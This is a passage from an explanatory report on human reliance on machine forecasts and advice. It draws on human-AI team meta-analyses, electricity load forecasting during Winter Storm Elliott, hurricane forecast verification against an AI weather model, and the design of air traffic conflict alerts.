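The loss came from decision tasks, in which participants chose among a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). Creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, showed an average gain (g = 0.19). That gain was based on only 34 results and could have been due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Accepting or rejecting an air traffic advisory is a decision task. A load forecast is a number, so it fits neither category neatly.

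Relative skill mattered more. Where people were better than the machine, the pair beat both (g = 0.46). Where the machine was better, the pair did worse than the machine alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same interface, the same pool of participants and a machine that was right 73 percent of the time in each task:

| Task | People alone | Machine alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
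| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine. The bird result fits this explanation, since averaging 81 and 73 could not produce 90. But the two tasks differ in more than people's skill. Someone may be able to check a suggested species against the markings visible in a photograph, but a hotel review may contain nothing they can check.

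The same three researchers have since built a system in which AI agents find new studies, extract the results and update the analysis. The October 2026 version of *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the same pattern from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People with a machine did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the machine did better alone (g = −0.35). When the researchers left out outlying experiments, the shortfall shrank to −0.20 but remained statistically significant.

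The new analysis covers only generative AI, such as language models, and excludes simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so it provides little direct evidence about load models or conflict alerts. Only 54 of its 451 experiments tested the machine alone, so the rest could not have shown whether a person and machine together did better than either alone. The earlier analysis found that explanations made no significant difference, while the new one found that people improved more when the machine gave explanations. The new comparison is exploratory, and experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways.

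In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, people made the final decision after seeing the machine's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the machine in advance. Their average gain of 0.22 was not statistically significant, but the 2026 analysis also linked dividing the work to better results.

### A constant weight in changing conditions

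The average weight people give to machine advice can look sensible even when the weight is wrong in nearly every case. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) tested what people do when they sometimes know something an algorithm does not. They expected people to use "naïve advice-weighting", which means averaging their own prediction with the algorithm's, with much the same weight each time.

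Suppose a load forecaster always averages their own forecast with a model's. The model then gets the same weight on an ordinary day, when the forecaster has no extra information, as on a day when the forecaster has information the model lacks, such as that a factory will close.

| | Ordinary day | Factory closure |
|---|---|---|
| **Model's forecast** | 10,000 MW | 10,000 MW |
| **Forecaster's own forecast** | 10,400 MW | 9,400 MW |
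| **Average of the two** | 10,200 MW | 9,700 MW |
| **Actual demand** | 10,000 MW | 9,400 MW |

The forecaster relies too little on the model on the ordinary day, which adds an error of 200 megawatts, and too much on the day of the closure, when the forecast is 300 megawatts too high. No constant weight is right for both days, because the best weight on the model is 100 percent on the ordinary day and zero on the day of the closure. A researcher who saw only the average weight of 50 percent might conclude that the forecaster trusted the model about the right amount.

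In the first online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products while able to see the algorithm's predictions. They showed the expected bias, which raised their prediction error by 20 to 61 percent. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants which factors the algorithm used, but not how it combined them. Participants became better at judging when and how to depart from its predictions, and their error fell by 25 percent.

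A third experiment encouraged participants to depart from the algorithm's estimate only on the basis of their private information, instead of averaging, and error fell by 34 percent. Following the same approach, the load forecaster would subtract the factory's 600 megawatts from the model's 10,000 and leave the model's figure unchanged on days without such news.

This experiment is closer to load forecasting than most experiments on advice, because participants predicted demand as a number and had some information the algorithm lacked. It also makes it harder to say whether people rely too much or too little on machines, because the same habit produces both errors and the mix of cases determines which one dominates.

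### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition to test whether people and statistical models together could predict world events better than people alone. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) reports how one competing system, SAGE, performed in a trial from April to November 2019. The trial included 1,085 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They gave probabilities for 398 questions on subjects such as elections, disease outbreaks and the price of petrol in Nairobi.

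The SAGE team randomly assigned its 547 forecasters to three groups. The first saw historical data, the second also saw a model's forecasts, and the third could also change the model's settings or adjust its forecast. A separate control group used a different platform with neither charts nor models. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened, and standardised the scores to allow for question difficulty. Lower numbers in the table mean more accurate forecasts.

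| What forecasters saw | Forecasters | Mean | Median | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No charts or models (control)** | 538 | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 |
| **Historical data** | 190 | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 |
| **Data and model forecasts** | 158 | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 |
| **Data and adjustable models** | 199 | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 |

Of the three randomised groups, the two with models did somewhat better than the one with data alone. Only the most skilled forecasters gained relative to the control group. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that model forecasts help skilled but not average forecasters, because people need enough expertise to know when and how to use them.

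The team let the third group adjust the models because earlier research suggested that people accept an algorithm more readily when they have some control over it. Forecasters used these options "very rarely", but that is not evidence that they ignored the forecasts on the screen.

The models' scores are better evidence that forecasters underused the forecasts. On 153 questions with suitable data, two of the models beat the simple average of forecasts from people who had not seen the models' forecasts. A typical forecaster would therefore have done better on those questions by copying either model. Yet seeing model forecasts improved the median score only slightly. Part of the reason is that SAGE could show them for only 177 of the 398 questions, which dilutes their effect on the overall score. In a related paper, *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, Abeliuk, Benjamin and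 colleagues (2020) started from evidence that people often mistrust and underuse such models, and developed a way to estimate how much forecasters trust a machine.

The SAGE team's software gave the models much more influence. Its best method for combining forecasts gave a model the weight of eight average forecasters on questions with a suitable data series, and four on the rest. The combined forecasts had a Brier score of 0.3065, about 10 percent better than the best human-only method's 0.3398.

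Only part of that improvement came from the models. A better way of combining people's forecasts accounted for about 31 percent of it. Adding the SAGE forecasters, some of whom had seen model forecasts, raised that share to 97 percent. The winning method also included the control group's forecasts, so it drew on more people than the human-only method did. In a separate analysis, the combined forecasts of groups that could see a model's forecasts scored 6 percent better, but this effect was not statistically significant on its own.

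World events are also hard for statistical models to predict. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, call the field "algorithm-unfriendly" because its data are hard to quantify and it is often unclear which past events are comparable. The SAGE team sometimes had only a few hours' notice of a new data source for its models. Load models are trained on long records of demand and weather, so a load forecaster who gave a model as little weight as these participants did would probably lose more accuracy than they did.

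### Why some people over-rely and others under-rely

In six experiments, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019, *Algorithm appreciation*) found that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This contradicts the idea that people generally distrust algorithms, but it is not by itself evidence of over-reliance, because people should follow the algorithm more closely if it gives better advice.

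Two studies of professionals suggest opposite problems with how people use AI advice. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes Ethan Mollick's account of an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 recruiters to judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. According to Mollick, recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. In the experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), however, professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and receiving the predictions did not improve their performance on average.

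The radiologists also treated the AI's predictions as independent of their own information. A load forecaster would make the same mistake by becoming more confident when a model agreed with them, even though both had relied on the same weather forecast. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these errors, it is best to give most cases to either the radiologist or the AI alone.

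Professional status therefore does not determine which error people make. Skill at the particular task has a clearer effect. Raees and Papangelis report that people who lack expertise rely more on AI advice, especially as tasks become more complex. Skilled forecasters in the SAGE trial gained the most from seeing models. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) likewise attributes the success of people working with language models more to their own abilities than to the models' benchmark scores. That experiment had only 14 teams with AI, divided among four models, so it could easily have missed differences between the models.

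Feedback can lead people to rely too little on machine advice. Benjamin and colleagues cite Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them err, and other work suggesting that people tolerate an algorithm's mistakes less than a person's. Someone who has never seen the machine fail has less reason to discount its advice. People may therefore rely less on the same machine in an experiment that reveals the correct answer after each case than in one that never does.

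Time pressure and the frequency of advice also affect how much people rely on it. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, cites work by Snyder and colleagues in which people relied on algorithms more when they had to decide quickly. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), people responded more strongly to advice when the algorithm gave it rarely. A machine that comments on every case may therefore have less influence in the cases where its advice matters most.

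The effect of showing advice before or after people answer is harder to assess. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants answered before they saw the advice. Researchers need that first answer to calculate most measures of reliance, but it may anchor people, as it may have anchored the clinicians in the studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed. The procedure could therefore cause some of the under-reliance that researchers measure. Someone who sees the advice from the start has no earlier answer to defend, but may adopt the machine's answer without forming an independent one. To separate the effect of order from that of the task, researchers would have to test both procedures with the same cases and the same machine.

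### From lay participants to licensed operators

None of these experiments tested air traffic controllers or grid operators. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis used novices, and seven used simulated AI. In nearly half, the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise. The AutoAnalysis results suggest caution about such samples, because people recruited through online task marketplaces gained less from AI than other participants did.

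The habits seen in these experiments are more likely than the numbers to carry over to control rooms. Despite years of training, radiologists misjudged how much their own information overlapped with the AI's, so there is little reason to assume that licensed operators would avoid the same mistake. A load forecaster could also get into the habit of adjusting every model forecast by a similar proportion. But the 20 to 61 percent increase in error that Balakrishnan and colleagues found can't serve as an estimate for a control room, because it depends on their products, their algorithm and how much private information participants had.

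Operators also work with the same tools for years, while most participants in experiments use a machine's advice only once. A load forecaster learns the actual demand within a day and can build up a record of when the model fails. A controller who acts on an advisory usually can't check whether it was right, because once an aircraft has been turned away from a predicted conflict, nobody can observe directly whether the two aircraft would have come too close. Controllers may therefore use a tool for years without learning how often it is right.

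## Electricity and weather forecasters who revise machine forecasts

Forecasters at grid companies and weather services usually start from a machine's forecast and change it when they think they can improve it. The outcome is soon known, but outsiders can only tell whether the changes helped if the organisation publishes the machine's original forecast beside the final one.

### From weather data to a load forecast

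PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023) describes how the company forecasts load. Starting six days ahead, PJM receives hourly weather forecasts from three vendors for 28 weather stations across its region. It averages them, giving more weight to the vendors that have performed better, and feeds the result into a set of models it has trained on three years of past data. It then takes a weighted average of the models' load forecasts to produce an "ensemble" forecast. The forecasts update every hour as new weather data and actual demand come in.

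To produce the next-day forecast, support staff review the weather, the models' recent performance, and each model's known strengths, weaknesses and biases. They then advise the dispatchers, who run the grid, on adjustments, and the two groups decide the final figure together.

Software could make some of these adjustments. If a model always runs 1 percent low on cold mornings, an engineer can correct it permanently, so the forecaster no longer needs to. PJM's method for holidays is already close to a formula. At least two days ahead, staff look at the weather and the models' errors on the same holiday in earlier years, and calculate a correction for errors that recur. Holidays need this extra work because schools and businesses close, people change their habits, and three years of data contain only three Christmas Eves, each on a different day of the week.

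A forecaster has a clearer advantage when something has changed since the training data ended. Rooftop solar panels, data centres and new appliances alter the relationship between temperature and demand. PJM watches for such changes and retrains its models, but before it retrains them, a forecaster may know of a large new data centre that the models do not account for.

A forecaster who learns that a data centre is opening or a factory is closing can add or subtract a number from the model's forecast. When the weather is outside the training data, as in unprecedented cold, the forecaster has reason to doubt the model but may not know whether its forecast is too high or too low. That is a good reason to hold more spare capacity, but not necessarily to change the forecast.

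The final forecast helps determine which power plants PJM schedules. PJM also holds an operating reserve of spare capacity that can start or increase output at short notice if demand exceeds the forecast or a plant fails.

### Wind and solar

Wind and solar output also depends on the weather, so a grid company needs to forecast the demand that its other plants must meet:

net load = demand − wind output − solar output

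Small errors in a wind forecast can cause large errors in the forecast of power output. Over much of a turbine's working range, the power in the wind rises with the cube of its speed, so wind that is 10 percent faster than forecast carries about 33 percent more power. In very strong winds, turbines shut down to prevent damage, so a small error in the forecast of a gale can mean that a turbine expected to run at full output produces nothing. FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) lists high-wind shutoffs among the causes of lost generation in that storm. FERC is the US federal energy regulator, and NERC sets reliability standards for the North American grid.

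Forecasters can predict the sun's position exactly, but not the cloud, fog and snow that also affect solar output. Rooftop panels complicate the demand forecast too, because they reduce the power households draw from the grid, so an unexpectedly cloudy day can look like an error in that forecast. A forecaster may also know about conditions that a weather-driven model doesn't include, such as wind turbines under repair, ice on their blades or an order to limit output because a transmission line is full.

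If the errors in the demand, wind and solar forecasts are independent, they partly cancel. Standard deviations of 400, 300 and 200 megawatts combine to √(400² + 300² + 200²), or about 539 megawatts, rather than their sum of 900. On the June 2023 day at ERCOT, demand near the peak fell short of its forecast by more than wind did. On another day, the same weather could both raise demand and reduce wind output.

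### Which revisions help

A revision brings a forecast closer to the outcome only if it is in the right direction and smaller than twice the model's error. If a model predicts 10,000 megawatts and demand turns out to be 10,300, raising the forecast by less than 600 megawatts improves it. A forecaster can therefore badly misjudge the size of a revision and still improve the forecast, but any revision in the wrong direction makes it worse.

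Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. At each company, planners adjusted computer-generated forecasts of product demand to allow for exceptional circumstances. In three of the four companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues attribute this to a general bias towards optimism.

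One likely reason for the difference in size is that planners make large changes when they have specific news, but may make small ones because the computer's figure looks slightly wrong. Suppose a load model has a typical error of 400 megawatts and is not consistently high or low. A forecaster who moves its figure by 100 megawatts for no good reason raises the typical error to √(400² + 100²), or 412 megawatts. Suppose instead that a factory that uses 600 megawatts will close tomorrow and the model does not allow for it. The model's typical error for that day is √(400² + 600²), or 721 megawatts. Subtracting 600 megawatts from the forecast brings the typical error back to 400, and even subtracting 900 reduces it to 500.

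Load forecasting probably leaves less room for useful revisions than the companies' demand forecasting does. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, describes the usual computer forecast in such companies as the output of a simple method that uses only one data series, such as a product's past sales. Planners could improve on it with almost any relevant news about the market. PJM's ensemble already takes account of the weather and recent demand, so PJM's forecasters need more unusual information to improve on it.

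The reasons for upward revisions may differ too. A planner may hope for high sales and so misjudge demand, whereas a grid forecaster may fear a shortage and publish a figure higher than the demand he or she expects.

Chen (2023), in *System Operations Report*, puts PJM's average load forecast error for December 2022 at 2.08 percent over all hours and 2.20 percent at the daily peak. These averages measure the models and the staff together. To measure the staff's contribution separately, an operator would have to save the ensemble's forecast before anyone changed it and compare its error with that of the final forecast over the same hours. Recording each change's size, direction and reason would also show whether small upward revisions do as badly in load forecasting as they did in the companies.

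### Winter Storm Elliott

PJM's models and staff both underestimated demand during a severe winter storm in December 2022. On 23 December, temperatures in PJM's region fell by 29°F (16°C) in 12 hours, the steepest drop in a decade, according to Energy Connects' *Biggest US Grid Had 23% Power-Plant Failure in December Storm*. The cold arrived at the start of the Christmas weekend, when demand is already hard to predict.

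PJM's forecasters warned dispatchers about the storm on Monday 19 December and briefed them daily from Tuesday. On Thursday, forecasters and dispatchers together raised the forecast of Friday's peak from 124,600 to 127,000 megawatts, an increase of 1.9 percent. Demand exceeded even the higher figure, so the revision was in the right direction but too small.

On Friday, forecasters and dispatchers worked on the forecast for Saturday, Christmas Eve. Demand was below the forecast at the time. PJM reports that the forecast team attributed this to the holiday and expected the effect to last into Saturday.

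Sotkiewicz's presentation on PJM's performance reports that at 5:45 a.m. on Friday, the company's forecast for 8 a.m. on Saturday was 119,745 megawatts, which was 8.62 percent too low. That implies actual demand of about 131,000 megawatts, more than 11,000 above the forecast. The error was nearly three times the 3 percent limit PJM aims for. The forecast may predate the team's conclusion about the holiday, so the figure does not show how much of the error came from the staff and how much from the models.

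The models had little chance of learning how demand would respond to the steepest temperature drop in a decade, because their three years of training data included no drop as steep, let alone one just before Christmas. The hourly updates may have made matters worse, because low demand on Friday would have tended to pull the models' forecasts down as well. People and models then made the same error because both were using the same misleading data.

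The staff's explanation was reasonable, since demand usually falls at Christmas. But demand could also have been low because the cold had not yet reached much of the region. PJM notes that gas pipeline companies reported on Friday morning that demand for gas had not yet picked up much, particularly in the east. A holiday effect would continue into Saturday, whereas the effect of a late cold front would end once the cold arrived. Comparing areas could have helped to distinguish the two explanations, because a holiday effect should also have made demand unexpectedly low in western areas that were already cold.

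This case shows a limit to the advice that people should override a model only when they have information it lacks. The forecasters knew something relevant about the holiday but misjudged how much of the low demand it explained.

The forecast error contributed to the emergency but was not its main cause. FERC and NERC found that, at the worst point, generators across the eastern US grid had 90,500 megawatts of unplanned outages and reductions in output. Several grid operators in the southeast had to cut off a total of more than 5,400 megawatts of customer demand, the largest controlled disconnection in that grid's history. PJM declared an emergency but did not have to cut off any customers. *Winter Storm Elliott Report Highlights Reliability Impact*, from MRO, a regional body that oversees grid reliability, attributes the disconnections to both the generator outages and higher-than-expected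 demand.

PJM had prepared for more demand than it forecast. Its *Winter Storm Elliott Overview* (2023) says that it called on more than 155,750 megawatts of capacity for 23 December, almost 29,000 megawatts (23 percent) above its peak demand forecast of 126,968 megawatts.

That margin depended on other forecasts, which also proved wrong. PJM relied on generating companies to report how much power their plants could supply. It also assumed that frozen wells would reduce Appalachian gas production by 2 to 3 billion cubic feet a day, but the loss was closer to 10 billion. Among generating units that had not run in the four weeks before the storm, 70.5 percent had a forced outage. A more accurate load forecast would not have corrected any of these errors.

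### Why the forecast should not include the safety margin

A forecast should state the demand the forecaster expects. The safety margin should then reflect how uncertain the forecast is and how much harm a shortage would do. The company can calculate the best margin if it knows the relative costs of a shortage and a surplus.

Suppose that being one megawatt short costs nine times as much as having one megawatt too many. Adding a megawatt to the plan saves nine units of cost if demand turns out to be higher than the plan, and wastes one unit if it does not. The company should keep adding megawatts until the expected saving equals the expected waste:

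9 × chance that demand exceeds the plan = 1 × chance that it does not

The two sides are equal when demand has a 10 percent chance of exceeding the plan, so the company should plan for the 90th percentile of demand. If forecast errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 400 megawatts, that level is about 1.28 standard deviations, or 513 megawatts, above the central forecast.

Adding a margin by planning for the 90th percentile instead of the central forecast more than halves the expected cost, from about 1,596 units to about 702. One unit is the cost of one megawatt of surplus.

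Suppose the forecaster adds the 513 megawatts to the forecast without telling the planner, who takes the forecast to be a central estimate and adds another 513. The plan is then 1,026 megawatts above expected demand, and the average cost rises to about 1,030 units. The company is very unlikely to run short, but it pays for far more spare capacity than the assumed costs justify.

Mixing a demand estimate with a safety margin also makes it hard to learn from mistakes. If the final forecast is 500 megawatts above the model's, nobody can tell whether the forecaster expected higher demand or wanted more protection. A reviewer might later conclude that the forecaster consistently overestimates demand and recommend a correction, which would remove protection that the grid needed. PJM's 2,400-megawatt increase before Winter Storm Elliott could likewise reflect either a better estimate or more caution.

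A separate margin can also change with the uncertainty. If the standard deviation of the errors doubles to 800 megawatts because a storm is coming, the margin should double to about 1,025 megawatts, even if the central forecast stays the same. Raising the margin is the right response when a forecaster distrusts the model but does not know whether its forecast will be too high or too low. A forecaster who can only change the central forecast has no good way to express that doubt.

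To set such a margin, the planner needs a probabilistic forecast, which gives a range of outcomes and their chances. Past forecast errors can supply the range, though they may not include a day like 23 December. PJM's seasonal studies do test extreme demand, using a 90/10 forecast, a level that demand has a 10 percent chance of exceeding. Before the winter of 2022–23, these studies found enough generation for every set of conditions tested.

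Elliott showed the danger of considering each risk separately. Suppose uncertainty about demand and uncertainty about plant failures each have a standard deviation of 400 megawatts. If they are independent, the combined standard deviation is 566 megawatts and the margin for the 90th percentile is 725 megawatts. If severe cold drives both, so that they always rise together, the standard deviation is 800 megawatts and the margin is 1,025 megawatts. A planner who assumed independence would set the margin 300 megawatts too low.

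### How hurricane forecasters compare with their models

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) publishes a comparison of its official forecasts with those of computer models. A similar comparison for electricity load would show whether load forecasters improve on their models. While a storm is active, NHC forecasters issue an official forecast every six hours, predicting the storm's track (the path of its centre) and intensity (its strongest sustained winds) for up to 120 hours ahead. After the season, NHC reconstructs what each storm did and calculates the errors of the official forecasts and the models over the same set of forecasts.

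NHC also compares its errors with those of a simple baseline that uses only past storms and the current storm's recent behaviour:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

Comparing forecasts with a baseline helps to separate good forecasting from easy weather. In 2025, the official forecasts of Atlantic hurricane intensity had an average error of 13.7 knots at 48 hours, 37 percent more than over the previous five years. But the baseline's error rose by 40 percent because the storms were harder to predict, so NHC's skill, measured as its improvement over the baseline, rose slightly from 39.4 to 40.7 percent. A grid company could use demand at the same hour a week earlier as its baseline to tell whether large errors in a month like December 2022 came from poor forecasting or from demand that was unusually hard to predict.

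*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for 2025, the first season in which NHC used AI models in live forecasting. One of these, from Google DeepMind, finds patterns in past weather, whereas conventional models solve the physical equations of the atmosphere. The "corrected consensus" in the table automatically combines several models, taking account of their past performance and biases.

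Average track error in 2025, in nautical miles:

| | 24 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours | 96 hours | 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Atlantic: official forecast** | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 113.9 | 168.5 |
| **Atlantic: Google DeepMind** | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 111.7 | 173.1 |
| **Atlantic: corrected consensus** | 31.3 | 52.5 | 87.4 | 118.4 | 162.4 |
| **Atlantic: European physics model** | 37.8 | 65.2 | 102.7 | 126.2 | 174.5 |
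| **Atlantic: US physics model** | 46.0 | 78.9 | 128.6 | 221.3 | 362.3 |
| **Eastern Pacific: official forecast** | 27.3 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 77.8 | 111.9 |
| **Eastern Pacific: Google DeepMind** | 27.5 | 38.7 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 87.3 |
| **Eastern Pacific: corrected consensus** | 26.3 | 43.2 | 57.3 | 81.5 | 121.3 |
| **Eastern Pacific: European physics model** | 35.1 | 54.0 | 71.0 | 99.8 | 136.1 |
| **Eastern Pacific: US physics model** | 30.0 | 54.5 | 78.2 | 119.0 | 159.1 |

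The official forecasts were clearly better than either physics model. They also beat the corrected consensus in most columns, so the forecasters improved on an automatic combination of models. Some of that improvement may have come from DeepMind's forecasts, which the forecasters could see.

But the official NHC forecasts were mostly worse than DeepMind's. Cangialosi and colleagues write that DeepMind "slightly outperformed" NHC in the Atlantic at up to 72 hours, but by their figures DeepMind's errors were 15 to 18 percent smaller between 24 and 72 hours. In the eastern Pacific, its error was 27 percent smaller at 96 hours. The samples are small, with 59 Atlantic and 49 Pacific forecasts at 120 hours. Many of these cover the same storm a few hours apart. DeepMind's model was also unavailable for the season's first two Atlantic storms and first five Pacific storms.

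Forecasters using machine advice mostly did not achieve complementarity on storm tracks in 2025. NHC could have reduced its average error at most lead times by publishing DeepMind's track unchanged. But at the start of the season, NHC had no record of live forecasts that would have justified doing so as a rule.

The official intensity forecast, however, was more accurate than DeepMind's at every lead time in the eastern Pacific, with an average error of 10.5 knots at 72 hours, against 12.9 for DeepMind's. In the Atlantic, the official forecast was better for the first 12 hours and about equal to DeepMind's after that. Always following DeepMind on both track and intensity would therefore have improved the track forecasts but made the eastern Pacific intensity forecasts worse.

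Forecasters also did well at predicting rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. Cangialosi and colleagues scored the forecasts by a critical success index:

correct warnings / (correct warnings + false alarms + misses)

For 2023 to 2025, NHC had a higher score than the models in both ocean basins. But the comparison covers only storms that did intensify rapidly, so it leaves out false alarms for storms that never did. It also starts two years before NHC began using DeepMind's model. A separate comparison included forecasts of rapid intensification that did not happen. NHC's official forecasts had smaller errors than the models at nearly every lead time in the Atlantic, but some models did better beyond 36 hours in the Pacific.

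NHC can also check its forecasters' estimates of the chance that a patch of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone, which they give in steps of 10 percentage points. In 2025 their two-day estimates were generally well calibrated in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. Their seven-day estimates were too low over much of the range in the Pacific and for estimates of 10 to 30 percent in the Atlantic.

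The "cone" on a hurricane map shows the forecast separately from its uncertainty, and a grid company should likewise keep its forecast separate from its safety margin. The cone's centre follows the expected track. The US National Hurricane Center sets its width so that two-thirds of the official forecast errors from the previous five years would fall inside. For the Atlantic in 2026, that gives a radius of 62 nautical miles at 48 hours and 200 at 120 hours. Every Atlantic storm in a season gets the same radii, so the cone doesn't show when a particular storm is unusually hard to predict. Similarly, a fixed reserve margin doesn't show when a grid forecast is unusually uncertain.

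### Accuracy and consistency in the 2026 season

By 2026, forecasters had a full season's record of DeepMind's model, but its track forecasts were still more accurate than the official ones. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports preliminary figures compiled by James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Up to 6 September, DeepMind's track forecasts were better than NHC's by as much as 30 percent at five days. The two were about equally accurate on intensity, for which the corrected consensus was best. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that DeepMind's track forecasts were still more accurate than NHC's in mid-October.

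The National Hurricane Center (NHC) gives up some accuracy for consistency. A model's predicted track can swing back and forth between updates, and officials who order evacuations need a forecast that does not change direction every six hours. NHC's forecasters therefore tend to move the official track gradually until they are sure a shift is real. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts had by far the smallest average track error but jumped around far more than NHC's. Franklin thought NHC settled on the right track sooner.

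Forecasters can also improve accuracy by moving their track gradually if many of the model's jumps later reverse. Suppose the model's track moves 60 miles east. If half of such a jump is noise on average, the best estimate is a move of 30 miles. Forecasters who move their track only 10 miles are publishing one that they expect to move east again at the next update, which makes the forecast steadier but less accurate.

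Average errors alone are not enough to determine how much of NHC's shortfall comes from this caution and how much from giving weaker models too much weight. NHC could find out by recording, at each update, both the track its forecasters think most likely and the track they publish. The difference between the two tracks' errors would measure how much accuracy NHC loses by keeping its forecasts consistent.

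Hurricane Isaias, in October 2026, shows how a forecaster can choose between models that disagree. Physics models predicted a track towards Louisiana or Mississippi, while the AI models predicted one farther east. In the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026), the forecaster, Papin, explained that the official track stayed close to the previous one and leaned towards DeepMind and the corrected consensus because these had been the most accurate track guidance that year.

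The choice was a good one. Isaias came ashore the next day at Destin, Florida, roughly 60 nautical miles east of where Papin's forecast had put landfall, near the border between Alabama and Florida. Lowry reports an analysis by the company HurriLab, which found that the main physics models had been too far west and at least 24 hours too late. DeepMind's model had predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours three days ahead, and its predicted location was the closest. However, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that, according to NHC's director, Michael Brennan, NHC's forecast of the storm's strength was better than DeepMind's.

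### How forecasters judge an AI model

Papin relied on DeepMind because of its record, which Lee and See would call trust based on performance. Forecasters have much less reason to trust its process. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that meteorologists are a little uncomfortable because they do not know why the model gets the right answer. Lowry, who has advised NHC, added that they also do not know why it might get a forecast wrong.

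NHC built up its trust in AI tools in stages. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says that the centre tested the tools before using them for operational decisions, and that forecasters gained experience with them during the 2025 season. He also argues that AI and physics models complement each other because they make different types of errors. That is a good reason to keep using physics models, but only if they are weighted by their accuracy. During Isaias, an equal average would have pulled the forecast track towards the wrong part of the coast.

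Hogsett also says that the official forecast is more skilful than any individual model, but NHC's own verification shows that this was not true of track forecasts in 2025. An organisation that wants forecasters to rely on each model to the right degree has to tell them when a model outperforms them.

How far a forecaster should trust an AI model depends on the model and on what it is predicting. The European weather centre's AI model predicted storm tracks about as well as DeepMind's in 2025, but its intensity forecasts were worse than a simple estimate from past storms, according to Local 10. In August 2026 the centre introduced a correction that cut the intensity error to a third in tests on the 2025 season. The correction applied only to the model's single forecast, not to the ensembles of many forecasts that professionals prefer. Forecasters therefore had good reason to trust the ensemble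 on a storm's track but largely ignore it on intensity.

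## Conflict alerts and false alarms in air traffic control

A controller may have less than half a minute to respond to a conflict alert, whereas hurricane forecasters have hours to decide how far to trust a model. How well the controller responds may depend on how many earlier alerts were false. Designers affect that number when they set the alert's sensitivity.

### How a conflict alert works

A conflict alert system uses each aircraft's position, altitude, speed and direction to project where it will be a short time later. The simplest projection assumes every aircraft will keep flying in a straight line at the same speed. The system then compares the predicted distance between two aircraft with a threshold.

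Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude are each flying at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute, towards the point where their paths cross. One is 10 miles west of that point and heading east. The other is 12 miles south of it and heading north. After t minutes, the distance between them in miles is

distance = √((10 − 8t)² + (12 − 8t)²)

The two aircraft start 15.6 miles apart. The distance between them falls below the required 5 miles after about 57 seconds and reaches its minimum of 1.4 miles about 25 seconds later. A system that looks two minutes ahead would sound an alert immediately. One that alerts only 30 seconds before the loss of separation would sound 27 seconds later.

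Predicting further ahead gives the controller more time but is less accurate. If an aircraft's heading is 5 degrees off the projected one, it will be about a third of a mile from its predicted position after 30 seconds and 1.4 miles away after two minutes.

Straight-line projections can also set off alerts when an aircraft is about to turn or level off. Suppose one aircraft is climbing at 2,000 feet a minute through 33,000 feet, with clearance to stop at 34,000, and another is flying level at 35,000. The projection puts both at the same altitude in one minute, although they will stay 1,000 feet apart if the pilot levels off as cleared. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin (2025), in *Signal Design Handbook*, call this a nuisance alarm, because the situation meets the system's criteria but needs no response. In a false alarm, the situation does not meet the criteria. They add that controllers using US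 ground systems cannot record that they have already dealt with a hazard, so an alert may sound after the controller has acted.

Some harmless encounters look just like dangerous ones at the point when the system must either alert the controller or not. A wider distance threshold or a longer projection catches more real conflicts but also flags more harmless encounters. With the same data and projection method, designers can reduce either missed conflicts or false alarms only by accepting more of the other.

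### Base rates and the cost of a miss

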